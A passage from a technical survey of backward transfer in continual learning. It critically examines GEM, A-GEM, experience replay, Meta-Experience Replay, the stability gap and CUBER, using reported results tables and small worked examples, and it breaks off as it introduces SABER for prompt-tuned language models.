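| Plain training | 53% / −0.08 | 49% / −0.25 | 43% / −0.40 |
| EWC | 55% / −0.19 | 59% / −0.17 | 61% / −0.11 |
| GEM | 86% / +0.05 | 88% / +0.02 | 89% / −0.02 |

GEM scores far better than EWC in every column. Part of the gap may come from how the experiment implemented EWC. The released code averages a task's gradients before squaring them, which distorts the importance weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned λ over a wide range, but this would correct only the overall scale of the weights, not errors in their relative sizes.

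GEM's BWT of +0.05 after one pass is doubtful. The paper's appendix gives a BWT of +0.0048 for the same setting, which matches the full accuracy matrix printed there. The +0.05 may be a misprint for +0.005 or come from a different run, since the two sets of results also give different accuracies for separate networks (56% and 62%). If the smaller number is right, the average gain was half a percentage point instead of five. BWT would then go from +0.005 to +0.02 to −0.02 as the number of passes increased, rather than declining steadily. With one seed, differences of this size could easily be noise.

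The matrices are better evidence than the averages. The next table tracks accuracy on the third rotation, with one pass through the data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the rates differ.

| Method | Learning rate | Just after task 3 | Highest later score | After task 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.003 | 53.3% | 66.5% (after task 6) | 28.4% |
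| EWC | 0.01 | 72.6% | 81.0% (after task 5) | 41.9% |
| GEM | 0.1 | 87.7% | 90.2% (after task 6) | 84.8% |

Later learning improved the third task under plain training, EWC and GEM, because neighbouring rotations are similar enough that training on one also teaches the network about the others. The improvement was largest where the first score was lowest, and smallest for GEM, which had already learned the task well. GEM's advantage was that it kept most of what it had learned as the rotations became less similar, while plain training and EWC lost their gains and much more. EWC's quadratic penalty therefore allowed a substantial improvement here, but a score computed only at the end of training does not show it.

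The gains that remained under GEM at the end were mostly on recent tasks. Tasks 14 to 19 each finished 2 to 4 points above their first scores, while tasks 2 to 6 all finished below theirs. The largest gain, 6.2 points, was on task 11, but it reflects a baseline measured during a temporary drop in accuracy. When training on task 11 ended, accuracy on all ten earlier tasks had just fallen by 4 to 6 points. Accuracy on those tasks and on task 11 recovered during task 12.

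On CIFAR-100, GEM's BWT was +0.0042, but individual tasks changed much more than this average suggests. Tasks 2 and 3 each gained 17.6 points and task 4 gained 7.6, while most of the others lost a few points. These three tasks came early in the sequence, when the network had seen only a few thousand images and its features were still poor. Task 2 first scored 45.4%, rose to 59.6% by the end of task 4, and finished at 63.0%. Most later tasks first scored above 60% because the features had improved by then, so these tasks had less to gain. The early gains are real improvements in the shared network, but they depend on starting from random weights with little data.

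The first task shows how much the result can depend on when the experimenter stops. Its score rose from 56.8% to 63.2% after task 4, then fell back to 56.4%. Under EWC, its score jumped from 29.8% to 42.2% during the final task alone, which turned a small loss into a gain of more than 11 points. With 500 test images per task, sampling error would explain only a few points of that jump, so most of it probably comes from the weights still changing a lot between measurements.

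On CIFAR-100, iCaRL's accuracy on the first task also rose, from 35.6% to 51.6%, although its overall BWT was −0.083. By Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's argument, iCaRL should be unable to improve earlier tasks because it uses distillation. But iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with the average features of stored examples from each class. It recomputes these averages with the current network, so better features can improve the classification of old classes even though distillation discourages changes in the outputs.

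The result on shuffled digits is the hardest to explain by related tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe the inputs of these tasks as unrelated, yet GEM's BWT was +0.0247, five times the value in the matrix for rotated digits. Later tasks could still help by improving the upper layers, which map features to the same ten digits, but the margin γ explains the gain at least as well. The first task received 100 steps of its own training, and the 19 later tasks then gave the network up to 1,900 more chances to train on the first task's stored examples. Running the same experiment with γ = 0 would show how much of the gain came from this extra training.

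*Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* (2019) tested GEM independently and found forgetting of 3.1 points on shuffled digits, with a final accuracy of 78.8%, and 11.2 points on Split MNIST, with a final accuracy of 86.3%. The shuffled-digits result suggests that the small gain in the original experiment should not be expected from GEM in general, though forgetting of 3.1 points does not strictly rule out a positive BWT on that benchmark.

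### Why longer training leaves less to gain

For a small step, an earlier task's loss falls by about α⟨g, g_k⟩, which can't exceed α‖g‖‖g_k‖. As training on the earlier task approaches a minimum, g_k shrinks towards zero, and so does this limit. The total possible gain is the training loss that remains when the task ends. In the one-weight example, halving the distance to the minimum cuts the possible gain to a quarter, from 0.08 when training stops at 0.6 to 0.02 at 0.8 and 0.005 at 0.9.

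This explains why the third rotation improved more under plain training, which used a very low learning rate, than under GEM. It would also explain a decline in GEM's BWT between two and five passes, if the decline is real. But five passes also involve five times as many training steps on later tasks as one pass, and those steps can damage performance on earlier tasks, so BWT could fall even if the possible gain stayed the same.

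EWC's BWT improved with more passes, perhaps because longer training brings the weights closer to the minimum that the penalty assumes for each task. The improvement came from less forgetting, and BWT was still strongly negative after five passes.

Estimation noise remains even after full training, and in the simplest case GEM handles it worse than a quadratic penalty. In the clinic example, a matching penalty let the estimate move from 22 minutes to 20.5, closer to the true average of 20. GEM would hold it at about 22, because the move raises the error on the first clinic's only observation. A rule that blocks every increase in training loss also blocks corrections to what the model learned from accidental features of its training data.

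GEM restricts a network with many weights less, because it allows changes that improve predictions on new examples while leaving the loss on the stored ones almost unchanged. But for a task that the network has already fitted well, the constraint favours updates that agree with the stored examples, whereas a penalty or joint training can give better accuracy on new data with a slightly worse fit to the stored examples.

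### Where the local test fails

The test ⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 predicts the change in loss only for small steps. Suppose the new task's optimum in the one-weight example is at 3, and the learning rate is 0.5. At θ = 0.6, a small increase in θ lowers both losses, so the update passes the test, but the full step takes θ to 1.8 and raises the earlier task's loss from 0.08 to 0.32. The next update fails the test, and ordinary GEM sets it to zero, leaving θ at 1.8 and the earlier task's loss at 0.32.

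Smaller errors of this kind can accumulate. When a corrected update has an inner product of exactly zero with g_k, the step still changes the earlier loss by about ½α²g̃ᵀH_k g̃, where H_k is the Hessian of that loss. This change is positive wherever the loss curves upwards. Because GEM compares each step with the current loss, not the original one, the loss can rise over thousands of steps without any single step increasing it much. Momentum, which adds a share of past updates to each new one, can also produce a step that violates the constraint even though the current gradient satisfies it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided this by using plain gradient descent.

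GEM can protect a task only as well as the stored examples represent it. Suppose the loss on the stored examples is lowest at θ = 1, but the loss on new examples of the same task is lowest at 0.8. Moving from 0.6 to 1.0 lowers the stored loss from 0.08 to zero, while the true loss falls from 0.02 to zero and then returns to 0.02. GEM would permit the whole movement because the stored loss keeps falling, even though the true loss ends where it started. On CIFAR-100, GEM's final accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples in total (two per class) to 65.4% with 5,120.

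The constraint also applies only to each task's average loss. If half of a task's stored examples would benefit from raising a weight and the other half from lowering it, their slopes cancel, and GEM detects no conflict in either direction. An update can then reduce the loss on some of the task's examples while increasing it on others.

Constraints from several tasks can together block all learning on a new one. With g = (1, 0) and g₁ = (−1, 1), GEM reduces the update to (0.5, 0.5), which still makes progress on the new task. Adding a second earlier task with g₂ = (−1, −1) leaves (0, 0) as the closest permitted update, so learning stops. A network with a million weights and nineteen constraints has far more directions it can move in, but related tasks often rely on the same weights, so conflicts can still remove most of an update.

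GEM's last limitation is training time, because it computes a separate gradient for every earlier task at every step, so each step takes longer as tasks accumulate. On the rotated digits, training took 135 seconds with GEM, compared with 11 for plain training and 169 for EWC.

### Permitting improvement and seeking it

Without a margin, GEM never uses the stored examples to improve an earlier task. If the new task's gradient is at right angles to the earlier task's, GEM leaves the update unchanged, even when a few steps on the stored examples would reduce a large loss on the earlier task. Whether the earlier task improves depends on the direction of the new task's gradient. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, argue that GEM "under-utilizes its replay buffer" because it uses the stored examples to constrain updates but does not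 train on them directly.

Hess and colleagues point to earlier comparisons in which replay, which trains directly on the stored examples, consistently reached higher final accuracy than GEM. GEM also suffered larger temporary drops in accuracy when a new task began, even though it is designed to prevent increases in the loss on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had rejected direct training because they expected overfitting, but Hess and colleagues cite later work suggesting that such overfitting does less harm than people had thought. This removes much of the original reason for using the stored examples only as constraints.

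Several variants of GEM explicitly aim to improve earlier tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) requires the update to lower the loss on stored examples, not just avoid raising it, and adds a parameter between 0 and 1 that balances this against learning the new task. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* treats GEM as a special case of methods that combine the new task's gradient with a gradient from memory, and proposes two ways to adjust the balance between them. The margin in GEM's original code also pushes updates towards improving earlier tasks, but only at steps where a conflict occurs.

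Hess and colleagues tested whether GEM's projection helps a model that already trains on stored examples. They replaced the new task's gradient with the gradient of a combined loss on new and stored data, then applied GEM's correction. On three rotations of the MNIST digits, with many steps per task, this raised final accuracy from 91.9% with replay alone to 93.7%. On photographs, it lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9% on five CIFAR-100 tasks that shared their labels, and from 22.8% to 7.1% when each of ten tasks added new classes. Training also took about four times as long, 252 seconds compared with 59 for replay alone.

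The margin is one possible cause of the collapse. With nine earlier tasks and a margin of 0.5, a single conflict can add the equivalent of four and a half gradients to an update, which makes the step much larger and the local test less accurate. The damage did not occur with three tasks, which fits this explanation, but the digits were also a much easier problem.

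## Averaged constraints, replay and gradient alignment

GEM checks each update against every earlier task separately. A-GEM (Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory) saves time by checking it once, against the average gradient of those tasks. Replay drops the check and trains directly on the stored examples. Meta-Experience Replay does this too, but also encourages gradients from different examples to point in similar directions.

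### One constraint on the average

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, pool the stored examples of all earlier tasks. At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch from the pool and computes the gradient of its loss, g_ref. With g as the new task's gradient, it solves

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0

If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is zero or positive, A-GEM uses g unchanged. Otherwise the solution is

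g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

This is GEM's correction for a single earlier task, without the margin. It removes just enough of the update to make what remains orthogonal to g_ref.

One earlier task can get worse while the average improves. Suppose the new task's gradient is g = (1, 0) and two earlier tasks have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average, (1, 1), has a positive dot product with g, so A-GEM accepts the update. A small step of size α then lowers the first earlier task's loss by 3α and raises the second's by α. GEM would change the update to (0.5, 0.5), which harms neither earlier task but halves the speed of learning on the new one.

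Chaudhry and colleagues measured how much accuracy the worst-affected task lost on CIFAR-100. On the stored examples, it lost 5 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. On test images, it lost 14 points under GEM and 15 under A-GEM. GEM therefore protected individual tasks much better than A-GEM on the stored examples, but only slightly better on new ones. Average accuracy was also similar, at 61.2% for GEM and 62.3% for A-GEM.

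A-GEM's main advantage is speed. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues describe it as about 100 times faster than GEM, but by their training times it is 7 times faster on shuffled digits and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100.

### Adding the earlier tasks' loss

Experience replay minimises the new task's loss plus the loss on stored examples. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tests a version in which each step combines ten new examples with ten random stored ones. The update averages the gradient on the new examples, g, and the gradient on the stored ones, g_ref, whatever the angle between them. Replay therefore keeps pushing down the loss on earlier tasks instead of only stopping it from rising, as a constraint does.

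In the one-weight example from the discussion of GEM, the earlier task's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and training on it stopped at θ = 0.6, where the loss is 0.08. If the stored examples represent that task well, replay with equal weights leads to the point halfway between the two tasks' optima:

| New task's optimum | Final θ | Earlier task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
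| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When the new optimum is 0.6, the weight is already optimal for the new task. GEM would leave it there, but replay still improves the earlier task and makes the new one slightly worse. When the new optimum is 0, replay leaves the earlier task worse than it started, because the new task gains more than the earlier one loses. GEM would keep the weight at 0.6, because it doesn't allow updates that make the earlier task worse.

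The experimenter can change this trade-off by reweighting the losses. In the last case, weighting the earlier loss 1.5 times as heavily as the new one would bring replay to 0.6, the same point where GEM stops. A larger weight would improve the earlier task even though the two tasks conflict.

### Overfitting to the stored examples

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues used two tasks of rotated digits to test whether replay overfits, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had feared. They stored only ten examples, one per digit, and the network memorised them. Further training on those ten alone cut test accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%, but training on the second task at the same time changed the result. The table shows accuracy on the first task's stored examples, then on its test examples.

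| Rotation between tasks | New examples seen | Replay: stored / test | A-GEM: stored / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100% / 86.2% | 86.6% / 82.5% |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100% / 91.6% | 100% / 91.5% |
| 90° | 1,000 | 100% / 69.4% | 73.3% / 52.1% |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100% / 33.4% | 100% / 33.0% |

With a 10° rotation, the first task gained more than six points, though it had been far from fully learned. Replay led at first, but A-GEM caught up. Plain training without stored examples also improved the first task when the rotation was below 20°, so the similarity of the tasks accounted for much of the gain.

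In the last row, with ten stored examples, both methods classified every stored digit correctly but got two thirds of the test digits wrong. Severe forgetting can therefore occur even when the constraint is fully satisfied on the stored examples or the replay loss is nearly zero.

### Rewarding gradients that agree

GEM and A-GEM take the angle between two gradients as given and correct the update if the angle is bad. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, try to change the angle itself. They look for weights at which learning one example tends to help with others, including examples that have yet to arrive. For randomly chosen examples i and j, their objective is

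minimise the average of L_i + L_j − α⟨∇L_i, ∇L_j⟩

The last term, weighted by α, lowers the objective when the two gradients point in similar directions. Minimising the objective directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation.

Meta-Experience Replay (MER) avoids this with Reptile, a method from meta-learning (training a model so that it learns better later). MER mixes the newest example with random stored ones and takes a gradient step on each in turn. It then moves the weights only a fraction β of the way from their starting values to the values reached after those steps.

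The reward for agreement comes from taking the steps one after another. Write g_i and g_j for the two gradients at the starting weights, and H_j for the Hessian of L_j. After a step of size α on example i, the gradient for j is approximately g_j − αH_j g_i, so the two steps together follow

g_i + g_j − αH_j g_i

If the examples come in random order, H_j g_i is on average half the gradient of ⟨g_i, g_j⟩. The combined step therefore approximately minimises L_i + L_j − (α/2)⟨g_i, g_j⟩ and needs only first derivatives.

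Riemer and colleagues checked whether MER made gradients agree more. On rotated digits, the average inner product between gradients on new and past examples was −1.65 with replay and +0.02 with MER. It also went from negative to slightly positive on the two other benchmarks tested. MER removed most of the conflict but produced little agreement. Inner products also shrink when gradients get smaller, so part of the change may reflect a better-trained network. Comparing the angles between gradients would have separated the two effects.

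### Reported transfer and what could explain it

The table gives average accuracy just after learning each task, final accuracy and the change between them in percentage points. The models saw the training examples one at a time. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and each alphabet is a task.

| Benchmark | Stored examples | GEM | MER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 20 tasks | 5,120 | 86.5% / 87.6% / +1.1 | 87.6% / 89.6% / +1.9 |
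| | 200 | 85.4% / 67.4% / −18.0 | 83.0% / 77.4% / −5.6 |
| Shuffled digits, 20 tasks | 5,120 | 80.5% / 83.0% / +2.6 | 86.4% / 85.5% / −0.9 |
| | 200 | 79.8% / 55.4% / −24.4 | 84.4% / 73.5% / −11.0 |
| Shuffled digits, 100 tasks | 5,120 | 59.7% / 56.8% / −2.9 | 59.4% / 62.5% / +3.1 |
| Omniglot, 50 tasks | 5,120 | 3.9% / 18.0% / +14.2 | 69.1% / 75.2% / +6.1 |

GEM gained 14 points on Omniglot, the most in the table, but this is the least impressive gain because GEM had learned almost nothing by the end of each task. MER's gain of 6 points is more interesting because MER started from 69%.

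All the positive scores on the digit benchmarks came from runs that stored 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training data. With that many, learning the later tasks also involved a lot of extra training on the earlier ones. In its best setting for rotated digits, MER took about a thousand small steps for each new example, nearly all of them on stored examples. Without a control that gives each earlier task the same extra training on its own data, these results cannot show how much the later tasks contributed.

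GEM's settings also support the suspicion that its gains on earlier tasks came partly from its margin, which adds training on stored examples. Riemer and colleagues tuned the margin separately for each experiment. GEM's three positive scores came with margins of 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four experiments with a margin of zero all gave negative scores. Three of those four also had small memories, which may explain some of the difference.

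On Omniglot, MER worked best with β = 1, which moves the weights all the way to where the individual steps led. MER is then the same as ordinary replay with one example per step and about 130 steps for each new character. Those steps still favour agreement, by the argument above, but the separate Reptile update contributes nothing.

MER beat replay on the digit benchmarks, and its advantage was larger when fewer examples were stored. On rotated digits with 5,120 stored examples, MER's final accuracy was 89.6% and replay's was 87.8%. With 200 stored examples, MER reached 77.4% and replay 70.7%. Repeating the experiments with 25 new random seeds led to the same conclusions.

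Riemer and colleagues also trained agents to play games. In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, they narrowed the gaps in stages. The agent with MER reached "Platinum" level on the first, easiest stage while it was learning the third. One would hope for this when a later task contains the skills of an earlier one, but the agent also kept practising on stored experience from the first stage.

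### Replay or constraints

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, with one pass through each task's data. CUB contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and miniImageNet contains photographs of 100 kinds of object. A ring buffer keeps the latest few examples of every class, and a reservoir keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. The table shows final accuracy.

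| Benchmark | Stored per class | A-GEM | MER | Replay, ring buffer | Replay, reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 1 | 62.1% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 68.9% |
| | 15 | 66.0% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 54.9% | 49.7% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| | 13 | 63.1% | 62.6% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 48.2% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| | 13 | 54.0% | 55.1% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| CUB | 1 | 62.1% | 55.4% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
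| | 10 | 62.5% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 76.5% |

Replay is the better choice in most of these settings, and on CIFAR-100 it also trained in half the time A-GEM took. The difference is clearest on CUB, where storing ten times as many examples barely helped A-GEM but added about ten points or more to replay. With one example per class, replay's lead over A-GEM on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet is too small to be meaningful, and reservoir sampling does worse than A-GEM on all three photograph benchmarks because it sometimes keeps no examples of a class. MER's scores are hard to compare with those originally reported, because Chaudhry and colleagues restricted it to one inner step to equalise the number of updates.

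Part of replay's advantage comes from repetition. On CUB, replay beat joint training by 11 points (76.5% to 65.6%). However, replay returns to its stored images many times, while the joint-training figure matches the one from the A-GEM experiments, where joint training saw every image once. The higher accuracy is a good reason to use replay, but it is not evidence that the bird tasks helped one another.

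Which examples are stored can matter more than whether they are used for replay or in a constraint. On shuffled digits with 200 stored examples, Riemer and colleagues got 55.4% with standard GEM, which keeps each task's most recent examples. Using a reservoir sample instead, they got 68.9% with a single constraint, a method close to A-GEM, and 69.5% with replay. Comparisons where replay uses a better sample than GEM does therefore exaggerate the benefit of replay itself.

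Better retention does not usually produce positive backward transfer. In the 2026 comparison by Awasthi and colleagues, plain replay had a BWT of −46.9 on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored examples and −41.5 with 4,000. On CLEAR-10, the same increase in memory changed BWT only from −10.0 to −9.7. Plain training without replay had a better BWT on CIFAR-100, −31.3, because it had less accuracy to lose. Its final accuracy was 1.7%, against 9.3% for replay with 2,000 stored examples.

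Negative scores are to be expected because BWT takes its baseline at the end of a task's own training, when the network has just seen all of that task's data. Afterwards the task has only a few stored examples and a shrinking share of each batch. Replay must make up for this reduction in data before the score can show any improvement.

### The temporary drop at a task switch

When training on a new task begins, accuracy on earlier tasks often falls sharply, then recovers partly or fully. Matthias De Lange and colleagues identified this pattern, called the stability gap, by testing models throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. Hess and colleagues found that it occurs even when replay uses all the earlier data. On five CIFAR-100 tasks with shared labels, accuracy on the first task dropped severely when a new task began. A better approximation to the joint loss therefore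 cannot remove the gap on its own.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Both weights are 0 after training on an old task with loss ½u², and the new task's loss is ½(u + v − 1)². Setting u = 0 and v = 1 solves both tasks. But the old task's gradient is zero at the start, so joint training initially follows only the new task's gradient, which raises both weights equally. With small steps, u rises to about 0.27 before the old task's gradient brings it back to 0.

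The gap can distort BWT when tasks are short. If the last task ends before performance on earlier tasks recovers, those tasks look more forgotten than they would after a few hundred more steps. If a task's baseline is measured during a drop, its later recovery looks like a gain from new learning.

In the two-weight model, applying GEM's correction to the joint gradient would almost eliminate the gap. Once u rises slightly above 0, raising it further conflicts with the old task, so the correction lets only v change. Hess and colleagues tested this combination on real networks in the preregistered experiments described earlier. They expected it to shrink the gap, speed up learning and improve final accuracy.

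The gap, measured by average minimum accuracy, shrank only slightly on rotated digits, where that accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. On the photographs in miniImageNet, final accuracy fell from 28.1% to 3.3% even with all earlier data available, so a shortage of stored examples cannot fully explain the collapse.

A-GEM's correction did no harm but made almost no difference. Adding it to two stronger replay methods brought no consistent benefit either. The likely reason is that the joint gradient already contains g_ref. In Hess and colleagues' version, the gradient during task t is g/t + (1 − 1/t)g_ref, which conflicts with g_ref only if

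⟨g, g_ref⟩ < −(t − 1)‖g_ref‖²

By the tenth task, A-GEM intervenes only if the new gradient opposes the old gradient nine times as strongly as it would need to on the second task. A-GEM never intervened in one set of CIFAR-100 runs with a single pass through the data.

More recent work has had better results by changing how training handles the switch to a new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives new examples zero weight at first and gradually increases it, and this substantially reduced the drop. The method would also work in the two-weight model, because v would have time to adjust before the new task could push u far. *STABLE* (2026) strengthens the pull towards earlier weights after a switch, and reports much better retention than Adam, a standard optimiser.

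*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also reduced the gap with a modified optimiser, under both joint training and replay. It notes that with only 1,000 stored examples, a temporary drop is hard to tell apart from lasting forgetting. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same drop and recovery in agents that learn by trial and reward, so the problem extends beyond image classifiers.

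Limiting how replay changes the network can slow the recovery of earlier tasks. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) restricts replay's updates so that they interfere less with current predictions. With or without this restriction, the gap was 1.5 points in versions that included a component called rotation and about 16 points in versions that didn't. However, unrestricted replay restored performance on the old tasks faster.

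## Choosing which earlier tasks to update without stored data

GEM and replay can check whether an update helps an earlier task because they keep some of its examples. A method that keeps no examples has to rely on records made while the data was available, such as the task's last gradient. CUBER and SABER use such records to decide which earlier tasks a new one may change, and both have produced positive backward transfer in experiments.

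### CUBER's two tests

Lin and colleagues built CUBER on Gradient Projection Memory, which blocks changes to a layer's weights along the main directions of earlier tasks' inputs. CUBER reopens an earlier task's directions if the new task passes two tests. Let g_t be the new task's gradient in one layer before training on it begins. Let g_j be the gradient that CUBER stored when training on earlier task j ended, and P_j the projection onto the main directions of j's inputs. The test for sufficient projection is

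‖P_j g_t‖ ≥ ε₁‖g_t‖

The new task passes if enough of its gradient lies along directions that task j uses. The test for positive correlation is

⟨g_j, g_t⟩ ≥ ε₂‖g_j‖‖g_t‖

The new task passes this test if its gradient points in a similar enough direction to task j's. Lin and colleagues set ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0, so any angle up to 90 degrees is enough, as in GEM. But GEM recomputes the earlier task's gradient at every step, while CUBER reuses the stored one.

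In the two-weight example from the discussion of orthogonal projection, the correlation test distinguishes updates that help A from those that harm it, which the size of the projection could not do. With half the squared error as the loss, A's gradient at the starting weights is (−2, 0). B's gradient is (−4, −4) if its correct output is 5, and (4, 4) if it is −3. The projection is 71% of the gradient's length in both cases. But the inner product with A's gradient is 8 in the first case and −8 in the second, so CUBER lets B change the first weight only in the first case, where the change would help A.

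CUBER runs the tests separately in each layer, so the same earlier task can be open to change in one layer and protected in another.

| Result for earlier task j | What CUBER does in that layer |
|---|---|
| Too little projection | Removes the part of each update that lies along j's inputs |
| Enough projection, but gradients conflict | Removes the same part, and learns a scaling matrix that adapts j's weights for the new task alone |
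| Enough projection, and gradients agree | Lets the new task change the weights along j's inputs, with a penalty on the distance moved, and also learns a scaling matrix |

The scaling matrices come from TRGP. To limit the effect of the choice of ε₁, CUBER considers at most the two earlier tasks with the largest projections in each layer for scaling or updating.

Updates that help task j at first may harm it later, as the weights approach the new task's optimum. CUBER therefore repeats the correlation test at every step, using the new task's current gradient and the stored gradient for task j. When the test fails, CUBER stops changing the weights along task j's inputs.

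But the stored gradient can miss a conflict. In the one-weight example, the earlier task's loss is ½(θ − 1)² and training on it stopped at θ = 0.6, where the slope is −0.4. If the new task's optimum is at 3, its slope stays negative until then, so the test never fails, even though the earlier task gets worse once θ passes 1. GEM would detect this because it recomputes the earlier task's slope. In CUBER, only the penalty limits how far the weight moves. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, and no scaling matrix, θ stops at 2, where the earlier task's loss is 0.5, up from 0.08.

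The penalty can also undo an improvement to an earlier task. In the two-weight example, B can reach zero loss by changing the second weight alone. With enough training, the penalty therefore pulls the first weight back to its old value, and A ends up no better than before.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lin and colleagues analyse plain gradient steps on a second task, starting from the weights w₀ learned on the first. Part 2 of their Theorem 2 guarantees that the first task's loss after k steps is no higher than at the start, L₁(w_k) ≤ L₁(w₀), if the correlation test holds at every step and the step size α satisfies

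α ≤ 4ε₂‖g₁(w₀)‖ / (H B k^1.5)

Here B is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, and H is twice the greatest curvature of the loss. Moving in a direction that agrees with g₁ lowers the first task's loss by an amount proportional to ‖g₁‖, while curvature can raise it by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved. The decrease is larger than the possible increase only if the steps are small enough.

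The permitted step size shrinks with the first task's gradient, so it reaches zero at an exact minimum. The correlation test is also uninformative there, because both sides of the inequality are zero and every new task passes. Near a minimum, the stored gradient may be mostly noise. Lin and colleagues stop training when the validation loss stops improving, so the training loss may still have a nonzero gradient.

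The bound also becomes stricter with more steps, since the total distance moved over k steps can be at most 4ε₂‖g₁‖/(H√k). In the one-weight example, H is 2 and the two gradients agree perfectly, so ε₂ can be 1. The bound then allows a single step to move θ by up to 0.8, to 1.4, where the earlier loss returns to 0.08. Over a hundred steps, it allows θ to move a total of at most 0.08.

Part 1 of the theorem compares one plain step with one projected step, and gives conditions under which the plain step leaves the combined loss of both tasks at least as low. One of them is

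ε₁ ≥ √[(1 + 2αH) / (2 + αH)]

The right-hand side is always above 0.70, but the experiments use 0.5. They also use ε₂ = 0, for which the bound in part 2 allows no movement. The guarantee could still apply to tasks whose gradients agree more closely than the thresholds require, but a task can pass CUBER's tests without meeting the guarantee's conditions.

Lin and colleagues go further in their Theorem 1, which states that for convex losses, plain training on the second task converges to the joint optimum. In the one-weight example, the theorem's limit on step size prevents this. If the new task's optimum is 1.2, the joint optimum is 1.1, but the permitted steps can never take θ from 0.6 past 0.8. The proof does support the weaker conclusion that each permitted step lowers the joint loss.

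### How much CUBER improves earlier tasks

The table gives final accuracy followed by BWT in points, from Lin and colleagues' main comparison. The 5-Datasets benchmark consists of five different image collections.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | Split MiniImageNet | 5-Datasets | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.8% / −2 | 52.0% / −12 | 88.6% / −4 | 90.0% / −4 |
| A-GEM | 64.0% / −15 | 57.2% / −12 | 84.0% / −12 | 83.6% / −14 |
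| Replay | 71.7% / −6 | 58.9% / −7 | 88.3% / −4 | 87.2% / −11 |
| Gradient Projection Memory | 72.5% / −0.9 | 60.4% / −0.7 | 91.2% / −1 | 93.9% / −3 |
| TRGP | 74.5% / −0.9 | 61.8% / −0.5 | 93.6% / −0.04 | 96.3% / −0.8 |
| CUBER | 75.5% / +0.13 | 62.7% / +0.23 | 93.5% / 0.00 | 97.3% / −0.02 |
| Joint training | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% | 96.7% |

CUBER had the best BWT in every column, and its accuracy was the highest of the sequential methods on all but 5-Datasets. However, its positive BWT scores are too small for anyone using the model to notice. On Split CIFAR-100, +0.13 points means about one more correct image per task. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.08, so the average is probably above zero.

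Almost all of CUBER's one-point lead over TRGP on Split CIFAR-100 came from avoiding the forgetting that TRGP showed. Subtracting backward transfer from the final scores gives the average score just after learning each task, which was about 75.4% for CUBER and 75.3% for TRGP.

CUBER also beat joint training on the shuffled digits, and Lin and colleagues attribute this lead to backward transfer. But BWT there was −0.02, so scores on earlier tasks did not improve, on average, after the model first learned them. The lead must come from higher scores when the model first learned each task.

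To test whether related tasks gain more, Lin and colleagues divided fifty CIFAR-100 classes into seven tasks, some of which shared five of their ten classes with a neighbour. BWT was +0.28 with CUBER and −0.18 with TRGP. They also measured the immediate effect of learning a new task on the earlier task that CUBER had selected for updating in the most layers. In three cases the selected task shared classes with the new one, and it gained only 0.50, 0.71 and 0.03 points. In a fourth case CUBER selected a task that shared no classes with the new one instead of a task that shared five, and the selected task still gained 0.07 points. If the tasks with common classes also shared training images, some of their gain came from training again on the earlier task's data.

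Raising ε₂ makes CUBER more selective and stops it sooner. On Split CIFAR-100, BWT fell from +0.22 at ε₂ = 0 to +0.03 at 0.2 and +0.01 at 0.5, while accuracy stayed between 75.5% and 75.7% and was highest at 0.2. The extra backward transfer had no visible effect on final accuracy. The ε₂ = 0 run has the same settings and accuracy (75.54%) as the CUBER run in the main comparison, but its BWT is +0.22 instead of +0.13, and this difference is unexplained.

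An independent test also found small gains. In *Learning After Learning*, Wong, Koh and Dobbie (2024) ran CUBER on five benchmarks and measured only the change in accuracy on the first task, averaged over all later stages of training. Accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 1.1 points on four benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on 5-Datasets.

### How SABER selects earlier prompts

*Turning Back Without Forgetting* introduces SABER, a method for large language models. The model stays frozen, and each task has its own prompt, a set of ten learned vectors placed before the input text. SABER selects some of the earlier tasks' prompts before training on a new task, then adjusts them near the end of that training using the new task's data.

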